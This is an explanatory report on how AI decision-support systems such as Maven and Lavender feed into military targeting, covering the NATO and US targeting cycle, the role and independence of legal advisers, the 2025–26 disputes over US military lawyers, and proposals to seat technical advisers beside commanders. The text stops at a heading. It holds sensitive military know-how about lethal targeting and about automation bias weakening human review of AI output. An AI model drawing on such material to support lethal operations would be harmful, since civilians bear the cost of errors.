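# Technical and legal advisers in AI-assisted military targeting

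## How does a military choose a target, and what does AI add?

Military targeting is the staff work of deciding what to attack, choosing the means, and judging afterwards whether the attack achieved its aim. Several armed forces now use AI decision-support systems for part of this work. These systems analyse data and give people assessments, predictions or recommendations, but do not themselves apply force. They pick out possible targets in surveillance footage, rank them and suggest ways to strike them. The result is an AI-enabled plan, meaning a target list, target assessment or course of action that the software helped to produce. A commander must then approve or reject the plan.

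Neither the commander nor the staff can fully check the software, partly because there are too many images. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2022 estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. A headquarters that bought software because its staff could not look at every image cannot rely on them to verify the software that way. The software is also opaque. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a 2025 study by Blanchard and Bruun for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warns that AI fails in ways its users can hardly predict or even notice, sometimes until after it has done serious harm.

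This is why there are proposals to put two kinds of specialist beside the commander. The legal adviser, a lawyer and usually an officer, advises on the law of armed conflict but does not make the decision. NATO commanders already have one. The technical adviser, a data scientist or engineer, can explain what information a particular system can and cannot reliably provide. What either could contribute depends on where in the process the system's output appears and what the law requires of the person who receives it.

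### The six phases

The United States and NATO both use a targeting cycle, a repeating staff process of setting objectives, choosing and attacking targets, and assessing the results. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) and the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which the Pentagon has since revised, divide the cycle into nearly identical phases. Suppose analysts suspect that a warehouse on the edge of a town holds artillery ammunition.

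In phase 1, the commander and a planning group set the objectives and the targeting guidance, which cover the operation's purpose, the kinds of target that serve it, and the limits that apply. In a NATO operation, the member governments, sitting as the North Atlantic Council, approve the broad categories of target. For example, if the aim is to stop the enemy's guns from firing, ammunition stores will qualify as a category.

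Phase 2 is target development, in which intelligence analysts compile a file on the warehouse. They establish what the building is, exactly where it stands, what it does for the enemy and how important it is to them. Intelligence staff at a higher headquarters coordinate a check on the quality of that evidence. The operations staff then lead the validation. A board of operations, intelligence and legal staff, chaired by the commander or a delegate, considers whether the target fits the guidance and the law and whether the sources are credible. The warehouse may go on the list of valid targets, a list of targets with restrictions, or the no-strike list.

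In phase 3, capabilities analysis, weapons specialists work out which weapons or other means would have the desired effect on the building. Certified analysts estimate the harm to nearby people and objects and check whether a different weapon or hour would reduce it. This work produces a draft list of targets in order of priority. Target nominations, which are proposals by a person or a system to attack a particular person or object, now compete for aircraft and munitions.

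In phase 4 the commander approves the prioritised list, which then has the force of an order to the air, land and maritime commands. Their planners and crews plan and carry out the missions in phase 5. They have their own duty to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the warehouse is not a military objective or that the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. In phase 6, assessment, intelligence staff estimate the damage, operations staff judge how the weapon performed, and together they recommend whether to strike again. NATO also wants civilian casualties tracked in this phase.

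The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that the order of these numbered steps is not rigid and that staffs run some of them at the same time.

How long the process takes depends mostly on the target. Deliberate targeting covers targets that the staff already know about and plan to strike at a fixed time or on call. The warehouse is one of these, since it will not move. For decades, US forces have planned each day's air sorties on a 72-hour timeline, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Dynamic targeting covers targets that come up during the current period of operations, usually the present 24 hours, such as a rocket launcher that rolls out of a tunnel and may be gone in ten minutes. The staff may already have a half-finished file on a dynamic target. If they have none, they still have to develop, validate and prioritise the target, but in minutes. A fast machine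 is most attractive under this time pressure, and also hardest to question.

### What the software contributes

Blanchard and Bruun sort the output of decision-support systems into three kinds. Descriptive output indicates what is there. To produce it, the system filters a mass of data and flags what seems relevant. Predictive output forecasts what will happen, such as where enemy troops will go next. Prescriptive output recommends a target to nominate or the best course of action. One system can produce all three.

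An AI system's descriptions are easier to check than its predictions, and its recommendations are the hardest to check. An analyst can compare a description with the image it came from, but can't check a prediction until the predicted day arrives. A recommendation also depends on someone's priorities, such as putting speed before fuel, and an engineer may have set those priorities long before the operation began.

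The Maven Smart System, the main American platform of this type, has elements of all three. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. The software company Palantir is the system's main builder. The CSIS explainer describes a single map display that merges feeds that analysts once had to collect from separate terminals, sometimes as printouts. In 2024, US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, search live drone or satellite video and put a yellow box around a potential target. This descriptive step enters the cycle at phase 2 for a planned target, or in the middle of phase 5 for one that has just appeared.

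The programme also uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A former technology chief of the programme has said that they can absorb thousands of these detections, find patterns across time and help analysts interpret what the adversary intends, which is at least partly prediction. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. This is prescription, and the work belongs to phase 3. The user can then order the strike from the same screen and watch its effects, which is where phase 6 begins.

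Other systems reportedly go further in phase 2 and nominate people as targets. Blanchard and Bruun write that the software compares a person's pattern of daily life with those of people already under suspicion, and flags the person if the patterns correlate. They regard phase 1 as still largely free of such tools, apart from wargames that may indirectly influence a commander's aims. The commander formally makes the decision in phase 4, but by then the software has influenced which targets people looked at and which ranked near the top.

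The public evidence suggests that AI makes targeting faster and reduces the staff it needs. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000, though this compares exercises with a war. Project Maven's first director, Drew Cukor, has argued that automation should give analysts more time to think, because they used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. It could, but a headquarters could also use the time saved to process more targets or to cut staff, and the exercise result concerns staff numbers.

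There is much less evidence that AI makes targeting more accurate or reduces harm to civilians. CSIS argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but the measures it gives are only of tempo and headcount. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the casualty-monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after the AI was introduced, though the AI did not necessarily cause the rise.

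By March 2026 every US combatant command was using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), and the Pentagon had decided to give it stable, long-term funding. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that the number of users rose from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 in September, during a campaign in which US forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, reports that the Pentagon's AI chief credits the platform with replacing "six, eight, ten" older systems. Those systems were slow partly because people had to move information between them by hand, but each transfer also gave someone a reason to look at it again. The operator course described in the U.S. Army's *Army's Combined Arms Command to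 integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* lasts eight hours and concentrates on practical use. A soldier can learn to use the interface in that time, but learning to recognize when the underlying models go wrong is harder, and a technical adviser would fill that gap.

### Where support shades into autonomy

Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Once activated, an autonomous weapon identifies and selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It operates only in phase 5 and need not contain AI; some classifications include landmines. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes the output and acts on it.

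That person is therefore the only safeguard, and the distinction holds only if they scrutinise the system's output. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the same equipment can fall on either side of the distinction, depending on how a force configures it and what orders apply. They also describe a less obvious case, in which the mode stays the same but the operator is short of time or trusts the machine too readily. Such trust is usually called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even against other available information. The operator keeps formal authority but passively approves whatever appears, so the system becomes an autonomous weapon in practice.

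American commanders reject that description. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March 2026, in a statement quoted by CSET. The assurance may well be accurate, but it does not answer the objection. In *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, the legal scholars Dorsey and Bo (2025) examine the reported Israeli use of such systems since October 2023. They dispute the common view that the systems are mere aids, because the systems take part in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. A person can therefore make every final decision while contributing very little to it, and how much that person contributes is also what matters in law.

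### Three legal tests

Under the law of armed conflict, any attack must meet three main tests. Distinction means that a force may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects, though civilians lose this protection while they take a direct part in the fighting. Precautions in attack means that a force must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, with the information reasonably available. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated.

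Software can help a good deal with the first two, since both depend largely on facts, such as whether there is ammunition in the warehouse, whether people sleep in the houses behind it, and when the street is empty. Proportionality also requires facts, but they are not enough to decide it. Suppose analysts expect a strike on the warehouse to kill three residents. If the shells inside are meant for an assault tomorrow morning, a commander might reasonably find that the harm is not excessive. If the enemy's guns left the district last week, destroying the shells would achieve almost nothing, and the attack could well be unlawful. The casualty estimate is the same in both cases, but the attack's value to the operation at that moment is different. That value depends on the commander's own plan, and the law provides no formula for weighing it against a life.

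A model trained on thousands of past decisions could show whether commanders usually accepted such a trade, but not whether they were right or whether this attack resembles the earlier ones in the relevant respects. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would conclude from the information available at the time, and someone has to make that judgment.

Armed forces were estimating collateral damage numerically long before AI. NATO has adopted the American method, in which analysts model the likely physical effects of a weapon on a particular place. NATO governments set a permitted level of expected damage for each operation, and each commander is assigned a share of it. If the estimate for an attack exceeds that share, the decision goes to a higher authority. Otherwise the commander may approve the attack, but must still decide whether the harm would be excessive. NATO has said the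 method is meant to "aid and not replace the judgement of the commander".

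## What do lawyers do in targeting, and what keeps their advice independent?

Commanders who have to weigh civilian lives against a military target can already ask a lawyer. Legal advisers have systematically vetted American air targets since the Gulf War of 1990–91, which makes them the obvious model for a technical adviser. They have no legal power to stop an attack. Treaty and customary law require states to provide them, and a US statute forbids Pentagon staff to interfere with their advice.

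### The duty to provide advisers

Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to make legal advisers "available, when necessary, to advise military commanders at the appropriate level". The advice covers how to apply these treaties and what to teach the troops about them. According to the ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, the negotiating states thought commanders needed help because fighting was becoming more legally and technically complex.

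The treaty doesn't define "necessary" or "appropriate", as the political geographer Craig Jones points out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Advice in Modern Aerial Warfare* (2021). A state could claim to comply whether it attached a lawyer to every brigade or kept a few at the top headquarters. The article also doesn't require a commander to seek legal advice before a particular strike, or to follow it.

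According to the ICRC, Article 82 binds only states that have joined the protocol, which applies to international armed conflicts. The United States has not joined and objects to many of the protocol's provisions, though not to this one. It is still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow consistently because they regard them as legally required. The ICRC holds that custom obliges every state to provide legal advisers, whatever treaties it has signed. The customary rule concerns state armed forces, so it does not cover insurgent groups.

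Some armed forces have written down how commanders and legal advisers should work together. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) sets out for commanders what to expect of their legal advisers, and for advisers what commanders expect of them.

### How lawyers reached the targeting cell

During the Second World War, military lawyers had almost nothing to do with choosing targets. "We were far down the line from the man who pulled the trigger," recalled Howard Brundage, an Army lawyer of the time. Jones, who quotes him, interviewed more than 60 legal advisers, commanders and other personnel about targeting, focusing on the American and Israeli forces. According to Jones, staffs in Vietnam still locked lawyers out of the rooms where officers decided on air targets.

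In 1968, during the Vietnam War, American troops killed more than 300 civilians at My Lai. An Army investigation listed poor training in the law of war among the many causes. The Pentagon then set up a Law of War Program, which gave lawyers a central part in training and in drafting rules of engagement, the orders that define when troops may use force.

Commanders also had a practical reason to want a lawyer nearby, because lawyers often had to tell them that something they had assumed to be illegal was allowed. Many veterans believed that the law of war had restricted them in Vietnam and contributed to the defeat. Military lawyers answered that many of the restraints had been political, and that the law gave armed forces rights as well as duties.

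In the Gulf War, legal advisers vetted planned targets from Central Command's headquarters in Tampa and from bunkers in Riyadh. After 2001 they worked around the clock at the air operations centre in Qatar, alongside lawyers from NATO allies. One lawyer told Jones of advising on well over 1,000 targeting operations in Afghanistan alone. General Mike Murray, who commanded troops in Afghanistan and Iraq, recalled in Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* (2021) that a lawyer always stood at the map board and "always got a say". He doubted that future wars would leave time for that discussion.

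### What a lawyer reviewed in the Kosovo campaign

Tony Montgomery was chief of operations law at US European Command during NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, and the legal member of the group that reviewed all fixed targets. His *Legal Perspective from the EUCOM Targeting Cell* (2002) shows what such a review involves.

In July 1998, more than eight months before the first bomb fell, Montgomery attended one of the first meetings of a planning group of officers from different branches of the staff. The group worked out possible courses of action, attached a set of targets to each, and kept revising both. A lawyer who attends these meetings knows why a target is on the list and can notice when the reason no longer holds.

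For each target, the lawyer then helped the staff separate what they knew from what they were assuming. The staff always made some assumptions, about the weather, the weapon's effectiveness, the presence of people or the impact on the enemy, and Montgomery found that these usually came to light only after someone had sifted the facts. At the warehouse from the previous section, the staff might know that a drone filmed crates going in last Tuesday, but they are assuming that the crates contain shells, that nobody has moved them since, that the workers go home at six, and that the enemy's guns will run short without those shells.

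The lawyer next checked whether each assumption was reasonable, given the evidence, the urgency and what the enemy was doing, and objected if it was not. Commanders must make a reasonable effort to uncover the facts, but "clairvoyance is not a requirement". For example, assuming that the warehouse is empty at night might be fair after two weeks of surveillance but reckless after a single drone pass.

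Finally, the lawyer considered the law, any other restrictions, the political and military aims and the available means of attack, and made a recommendation, which could favour the attack. Montgomery saw it as part of the job to advise on the right to use force as well as on restraint. He describes the last step, weighing innocent lives against the value of the target, as subjective. The lawyer and anyone else involved could offer an opinion on it, but the commander decided.

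The method works only if someone can see the assumptions. In 1999 a lawyer could question the analyst who had made them. In an AI-enabled plan, some are inside the model, for example in the images used to train it to recognize an ammunition store, and legal training does not help anyone find them. Montgomery also noted that forces had become much better at hitting targets than at knowing which ones they had to hit to get the result they wanted, a problem that better legal advice would not have solved.

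### Advice and veto

Montgomery writes that legal advisers do not "approve or disapprove targets", but in practice the line between advising and approving is less clear. Lawyers told Jones that commanders often asked them "can we go ahead?", as though they could grant permission. One said his advice seemed to have an "almost divine power". Another felt more like a chaplain, because commanders also came to him for moral absolution.

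During the war against the Islamic State, a special operations task force in Baghdad gave its lawyers and other specialists something close to a veto over strikes. Lawyers, air controllers and other specialists each held a table-tennis paddle, green on one side and red on the other. The commander authorised the strike once every paddle showed green, which sometimes took seconds, according to a military official who worked there. The power to block a strike with a red paddle came from the task force's own procedure, not from the law of war. This arrangement ensures that nobody can overlook the lawyer, but a commander who takes a row of green paddles as permission may stop weighing the harm personally. Critics fear the same thing when a machine makes the recommendation.

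Where no such procedure exists, a commander can reject the advice and attack. Jones documents a case in Afghanistan in which a commander wanted to strike a convoy. The legal adviser made it "crystal clear" that the strike should not go ahead, because nobody had positively identified the target and children were present. The commander disregarded the advice, and the vehicles turned out to be carrying civilians who had no part in the fighting.

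Overruling a lawyer is not in itself a breach of the law of war, because the lawyer may have been wrong or too cautious. But the advice can later serve as evidence of what the commander knew. An American military lawyer can also raise the disagreement with a higher command, since Article 6 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice lets a command's chief lawyer communicate directly with the lawyer of a superior command. This helps only if someone higher up intervenes before the strike.

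Commanders and planners can find it easier not to ask for legal advice. One well-known air force planner in the Gulf War had the planning cell's lawyer sent away because of a "clash of personalities". Some of the commanders Jones heard about kept a lawyer beside them day and night, while others preferred to reach one by pager. Most absences had practical causes, such as the lawyer being asleep or on the far side of the base, and the centre in Qatar moved its lawyers' quarters nearer to the operations floor for this reason. Still, many advisers stressed the importance of getting along with the staff, and some had to ask for a seat at meetings. Advisers who depend on goodwill for access have a reason to save their objections for the worst cases.

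US law forbids anyone in the Department of Defense, military or civilian, to interfere when lawyers in Army units "give independent legal advice to commanders" (FindLaw, *10 U.S.C. § 7037*). The same clause protects the Army's top uniformed lawyer, the Judge Advocate General, when advising the service's civilian secretary or its chief of staff. The Navy and the Air Force have equivalent laws. The official text of the Army statute on GovInfo also requires a board of officers to recommend any candidate for Judge Advocate General, which makes it harder to appoint a favourite.

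The protection is narrow. The clause makes it illegal for a general to order a lawyer to change an opinion, but it does not require the general to seek one, and it does not mention dismissal. It also covers only lawyers, so a data scientist on the same staff who told the general that a model was unreliable could not invoke it.

### Do lawyers restrain attacks or help to justify them?

Jones's interviews support both the view that lawyers protect civilians, by catching weak assumptions and making commanders hesitate, and the view that they mainly make attacks easier to carry out and to defend afterwards. The lawyer with the "almost divine power" said that his advice could lead commanders to depart from their intuition. Another called legal support a vital psychological component in getting people to "kill other human beings in the name of the state". The lawyers who reformed the system after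 Vietnam openly presented the law as a tool for fighting wars.

Lawyers have the least influence over attacks on dynamic targets, where their part is smaller and more hurried. People who doubt that lawyers do much to restrain attacks can point out that about 85 per cent of targets were dynamic in the campaign that the United States and its allies began against the Islamic State in 2014. Human Rights Watch, whose investigation Jones cites, found that time-sensitive strikes tend to cause more civilian casualties than planned ones. Lawyers' greater involvement in planned strikes does not explain the whole difference, because those strikes usually also have better intelligence and give everyone more time to think.

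A lawyer also depends on the facts that the staff supply. Some of the lawyers Jones interviewed said they were "fact happy" about planned targets, meaning they had high confidence in the intelligence. But intelligence can be badly wrong. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Afghanistan, at first called "righteous", killed ten civilians instead of the supposed Islamic State target. If the staff misidentify the people in a car, a lawyer can apply every rule correctly and still advise that a strike on it is lawful.

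Lawyers have a good answer to the charge that they merely justify attacks, but it is weaker on proportionality. The law of war permits a great deal of killing, and an adviser who confirms that a lawful attack is lawful has given correct advice. Commanders would soon stop listening to an adviser who always said no, and that adviser could then not prevent an unlawful strike. But the proportionality test is so open that a capable lawyer can often make a respectable case for the attack the commander already wants, and the commander may notice only that the lawyer approved it.

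The two views are compatible, since the same lawyer can stop one bad strike and ease a commander's conscience about the next. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would need to compare similar strikes with and without legal review, or at least count how often advice changed a plan. Interviews cannot provide this evidence, and many of Jones's interviewees had done the job themselves, which gave them a personal stake in believing that it mattered.

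### US military lawyers since February 2025

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, according to JURIST's *JAG Firings Spark Concerns About US Military Legal Oversight* (2025). Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026) counts only the Army and Air Force dismissals. Hegseth's reason, quoted in Defense One's *Hegseth memo calls for sweeping, open-ended review of Pentagon's legal system* (2026), was that the lawyers were "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander in chief".

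The reason for the dismissals is more troubling than the dismissals themselves. A defence secretary may legitimately want different people in senior posts, but an independent adviser must sometimes be a roadblock. Any damage would be hard to detect, because a lawyer who softens an opinion to protect their career leaves no record of the stronger version.

The administration also lent military lawyers to civilian agencies. In its first year it approved more than 600 of them to serve temporarily as immigration judges under the Justice Department, Defense One reports, and it later sent dozens to work as federal prosecutors.

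On 11 March 2026 Hegseth ordered a "ruthless, no-excuses review" of the department's legal offices, according to *Hegseth calls for assessment, alignment of DOW legal functions, operations* by the Pentagon's own reporter Olay (2026). The written order, the Department of War's *Directed Assessment and Alignment of Legal Functions* (2026), uses milder language. In it Hegseth complains of duplicated work, unclear responsibilities and uniformed lawyers doing jobs that civilians could do. Under the recommended division, civilian lawyers would handle matters such as contracts, patents and real estate. Uniformed lawyers would keep military operations and the law of armed conflict, and would issue the authoritative opinions on them in coordination with the civilian general counsels. Any changes must preserve the uniformed lawyers' statutory independence, and their chiefs may be considered for three-star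 rank.

Hegseth said he wanted military lawyers to return to "advising commanders in the fight", Stars and Stripes (2026) reported. If the services carried out the order as written, a targeting cell could well get more legal help. But critics distrust the order's purpose. Current and former military lawyers told Defense One for *Hegseth orders ‘ruthless’ review of JAGs* (2026) that they feared he would gut legal oversight of the administration's actions. Experts quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD launches review of legal offices* (2026) warned that the review could reduce the number of experienced lawyers. Hegseth weakened his case by complaining of lawyers "stuck doing civilian side work" after he had himself authorised lending military lawyers to the Justice Department.

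The services had 45 days to report, but the deadline passed without any published results, Just Security noted. In May, Hegseth created a standing panel under the Pentagon's general counsel, Earl Matthews, to examine the entire military legal system. Hegseth wrote that the review was "not about diminishing the essential role" of legal experts. The previous year, he had disbanded an independent panel of 13 experts that reported to Congress on military justice, according to Military Times' *Hegseth orders broad review of military legal system* (2026).

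Steve Lepper, a retired Air Force lawyer, told Defense One that the Pentagon was taking over oversight that belonged to Congress. He also said serving lawyers had told him that nobody was asking for their views on the legal opinions covering the Iran war and the strikes on boats. According to Lepper, White House lawyers wrote most of these opinions, and military lawyers then had to implement them. His account is second-hand and concerns the legal basis for whole campaigns, so it does not show that lawyers are missing from the cells that review individual targets. But if it is accurate, a lawyer in such a cell may be applying a legal position that no senior military lawyer had a chance to question.

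Congress is divided over the loans of military lawyers to civilian roles. In June 2026, Republicans on a House panel removed a provision that would have limited the loans (Novelly, 2026, *GOP lawmakers axe provision to limit the use of JAGs*). But the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would have Congress's watchdog agency investigate how the loans affect morale and readiness (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026, *Pentagon’s use of JAGs in civilian roles would be probed*).

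In July Brigadier General Eric Widmar, legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, announced his retirement nearly a year before the end of his term. Rutledge (2026), in *Senior Military Adviser to Joint Chiefs Is Retiring Earlier Than Expected*, describes this as part of a longer run of departures. But Widmar gave family reasons and did not mention any dispute over his advice.

The March order called for any changes to be in place by mid-September. On 4 November a Pentagon news headline, preserved in Semblen's *Pentagon Official Discusses Forthcoming Review of Military Legal System* (2026), still described a review as "forthcoming". Two weeks later Hegseth announced the nomination of Rear Admiral Jonathan Stephens as the Navy's second most senior uniformed lawyer (Newsroom America, 2026).

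## Who would put engineers and data scientists beside commanders, and where has it been done?

The law of armed conflict requires states to give commanders access to lawyers, but it does not require them to provide anyone who understands the software. Since 2021, several people and organisations have proposed ways to fill that gap. Armed forces have also sent many engineers to work among soldiers, though mostly for work other than helping commanders decide on targets.

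An engineer at a headquarters can build the tool, keep it running or judge its output. In the warehouse example from the first section, building means training a model to recognise ammunition stores and designing the screen that displays its detections. Keeping it running means restoring the drone feed when it fails and installing new versions. Judging the output, the job closest to the legal adviser's, means telling the commander before the strike that the model's high confidence score means little, because the model was trained on pictures of desert depots and this town is under snow. One person can do all three jobs, but a headquarters with many engineers building tools may still have nobody assigned to question the output.

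### What the proposals ask for

In April 2021, Robert Work suggested giving commanders an AI advocate, the proposal most like a technical version of the legal adviser. Work was vice-chair of a national commission on AI and a former deputy defence secretary who had founded Project Maven. According to USNI News' *Artificial Intelligence Advocate Could Help Commanders in Battle* (2021), he compared the post to that of the staff judge advocate, the military lawyer who served commanders "at all levels of command" in the war on terror. The AI advocate would explain how to use the technology in combat, warn a commander who was selecting targets that "this could happen", raise concerns about collateral damage and make sure the mission complied with humanitarian law.

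Work proposes giving engineers and data scientists a permanent seat with the commander, but this mixes two kinds of expertise. A data scientist can warn that a model tends to miss people under trees, which affects the estimate of civilian harm. The lawyer and the commander decide whether the strike would be lawful given that harm, and knowing how the model works does not help anyone make that judgment.

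CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making*, published in April 2025, proposes relying more on the people who already use the system. Operators would learn its capabilities and limits, and those involved in lethal operations would take exams for an official qualification. Units would need regular certification and would share performance figures with data scientists, operations analysts and testing experts. Each unit would also have a Responsible AI officer to teach colleagues about AI, document errors and harm, and report them to a higher authority. The role would be modelled on existing military safety programmes.

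A safety officer is a good model for learning from mistakes, but not for stopping a particular strike, because safety officers study accidents and change procedures without being expected to clear every take-off. Similarly, CSET's data scientists could see that a system had performed badly last month, but might hear about the warehouse only after it had been destroyed.

The Red Cross proposal is looser. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 11 April 2025, recommends involving "advisers with multidisciplinary expertise and diverse backgrounds" in the design, development and use of decision-support systems. This recommendation concerns reducing bias, such as bias by gender, race or disability, so the advisers could as easily be specialists on the local population as engineers. They would still be involved once the systems are in use,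 but the ICRC does not say that they should sit with the commander. It separately recommends training every user to understand how a system generates its output and to resist automation bias.

The most recent proposal, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), recommends data and evaluation support teams at the US combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations for a region or a function. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office would provide the resources, and the staff would bring experience from industry, universities and the armed forces. In 2021, Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced similar data teams for all 11 commands, according to Seapower's *DOD data assistance teams going to combatant commanders in new AI initiative*. "Flyaway teams" of technical experts were to follow within 60 to 90 days and help the commands automate their work.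 The 2026 proposal adds evaluation, but the teams' main purpose would still be to help develop and deploy tools.

| Proposed by | Specialist | Where | Authority | Answers to | Permanent seat with the commander? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work, as reported by USNI News | AI advocate | At the commander's side | Advice and warnings | Unspecified | Yes |
| CSET | Responsible AI officer | In each unit | Teaches, documents and reports | Reports incidents to a higher authority | No, a post in the unit |
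| CSET | Data scientists and testing experts | Unspecified | Review performance figures | Unspecified | No, access only |
| ICRC | Multidisciplinary advisers | In design, development and use | Unspecified | Unspecified | No, access, with separate training for users |
| Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco | Data and evaluation teams | At combatant commands | Support development and deployment | Resourced by the Pentagon's AI office | No, support for the headquarters |

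None of these proposals gives specialists the power to stop a strike or the legal protection from interference that American military lawyers have.

### Engineers at the 18th Airborne Corps

The best-documented example of engineers working with targeting staff is the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a rapid-deployment force. It refined Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with simulations and ended with units firing live rounds at practice targets. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the project, draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to one exercise in June 2023.

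Most of the engineers worked for private companies. At least 21 software and AI companies took part, and perhaps as many as 70. A contractor, ECS Federal, added and dropped companies as the project's needs changed. Palantir sent field service engineers to the corps's base in North Carolina and on several deployments abroad. At the exercises, field engineers worked alongside soldiers and marines, taught them to use the system and noted which features the troops found useful or frustrating.

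Development ran in 90-day cycles timed to match military exercises, so developers quickly found out whether a new version worked. When changing weather made one algorithm less accurate, for example, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco thinks this contact between soldiers and developers probably also produced the intuitive interface, a workflow that suited the corps's normal procedures, and easier sharing of sensitive information with allies.

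General Michael Kurilla, who commanded the corps, judged the project by how efficient targeting became rather than by software milestones. The first test, in August 2020, did not go especially well. But the corps eventually matched the 2003 targeting cell, which many regard as the most efficient in US military history, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000.

This saves an impressive amount of labour, but it is weak evidence for using technical advisers. The 20 people are the members of the targeting cell, so the figure presumably excludes the company engineers who made such a small cell possible. Probasco does not report how often either cell misidentified a target, or compare the corps with a similar unit that had no embedded engineers. Army leaders hope that Maven will let units make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If a cell of 20 divided those decisions equally, each person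 would have 72 seconds per decision.

The engineers mostly built and maintained the tool, while soldiers judged its output. Some soldiers turned off algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. This is encouraging for image recognition, but a soldier would find it much harder to notice that a ranking of targets had become worse.

The person closest to a technical adviser was Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, the corps's AI fires officer. He was an experienced artilleryman who also understood AI's capabilities and limitations and the Army's contracting rules. Someone with that background could explain to a commander, in artillery terms, why a model was likely to fail. But O'Callaghan was also responsible for developing the system, so he would have had to judge his own project.

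### Specialists inside other headquarters

During the 2026 Iran war, US Transportation Command put its own technical staff among its operators for the first time. The command moves troops and cargo around the world and does not choose targets. Vincent (2026) reports in *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* that data scientists and engineers from the command's analysis centre moved from a separate building to the operations centre floor, where they could follow the fighting on the same screens as everyone else. Operators brought them problems, and the specialists had to deliver a basic working tool within 24 hours.

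They made about 33 apps in the first two weeks. One picked out State Department cables likely to affect the command's work, such as those about restrictions on bases or overflights, for its political adviser. Another summarized the past day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that had occupied four or five people for hours. These figures come from the command's chief data and AI officer, Ryan Samuelson, who directed the work, and they measure speed and output rather than accuracy.

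The specialists were again building tools, but the seating arrangement would also suit a technical adviser. They already worked for the command, so it did not need to recruit anyone, and they could see what was happening when someone asked for help. A targeting headquarters could seat its own specialists the same way and ask a few of them to check the software's output instead of writing more software.

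Central Command, which chooses targets, appointed the computer scientist Andrew Moore as its first AI adviser in 2023. Breaking Defense reported that the regional commands had chief data officers at the time but no designated AI experts. Central Command wanted technical talent but had not advertised the post, and Moore got it after contacting the command himself. His appointment is a precedent for having an AI specialist at a senior headquarters, though advising a command on technology is a much broader job than reviewing individual targets.

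### The Israeli target room

The clearest claim that engineers review individual targets comes from Israel. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the military had used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants, with errors in about 10 per cent of cases. *Artificial Intelligence in the Battlefield* (2024), a reply published by Opinio Juris, called that figure alarming if accurate, but argued that Lavender was used only at a very early stage. According to the reply, an intelligence officer's decision then went to a "target room", where lawyers, operational advisers, engineers and more senior intelligence officers revised the proposed target and sometimes rejected it.

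One of the two authors, Tal Mimran, had been a reserve legal adviser to the head of the Israeli military's southern command and had represented Israel before UN human rights bodies. Mimran is well placed to know the official procedure but is hardly disinterested. Even if the description is accurate, a list of who is present does not show what the engineers check, how much time they have, or whether anyone listens to them.

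There is little independent evidence. Human Rights Watch (2024) could not document when and where the Israeli military used such tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence, but warned that they might be increasing the risk to civilians. The NZ Herald, citing two former senior military leaders, reported that an internal audit found that some systems for processing Arabic failed to understand key slang. Engineers in a target room should know about such a flaw and warn the others, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

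The target room also works within limits that engineers do not set. Mimran told the newspaper that in 2014 the military accepted the death of one civilian in an attack on a high-level militant. The NZ Herald reports that by the Gaza war the accepted number had risen to about 15 for a low-level militant. An engineer can improve the estimate of how many civilians are in a building, but a more accurate estimate of 14 will not stop the attack if the military accepts 15 deaths.

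### New technical posts in the US Army

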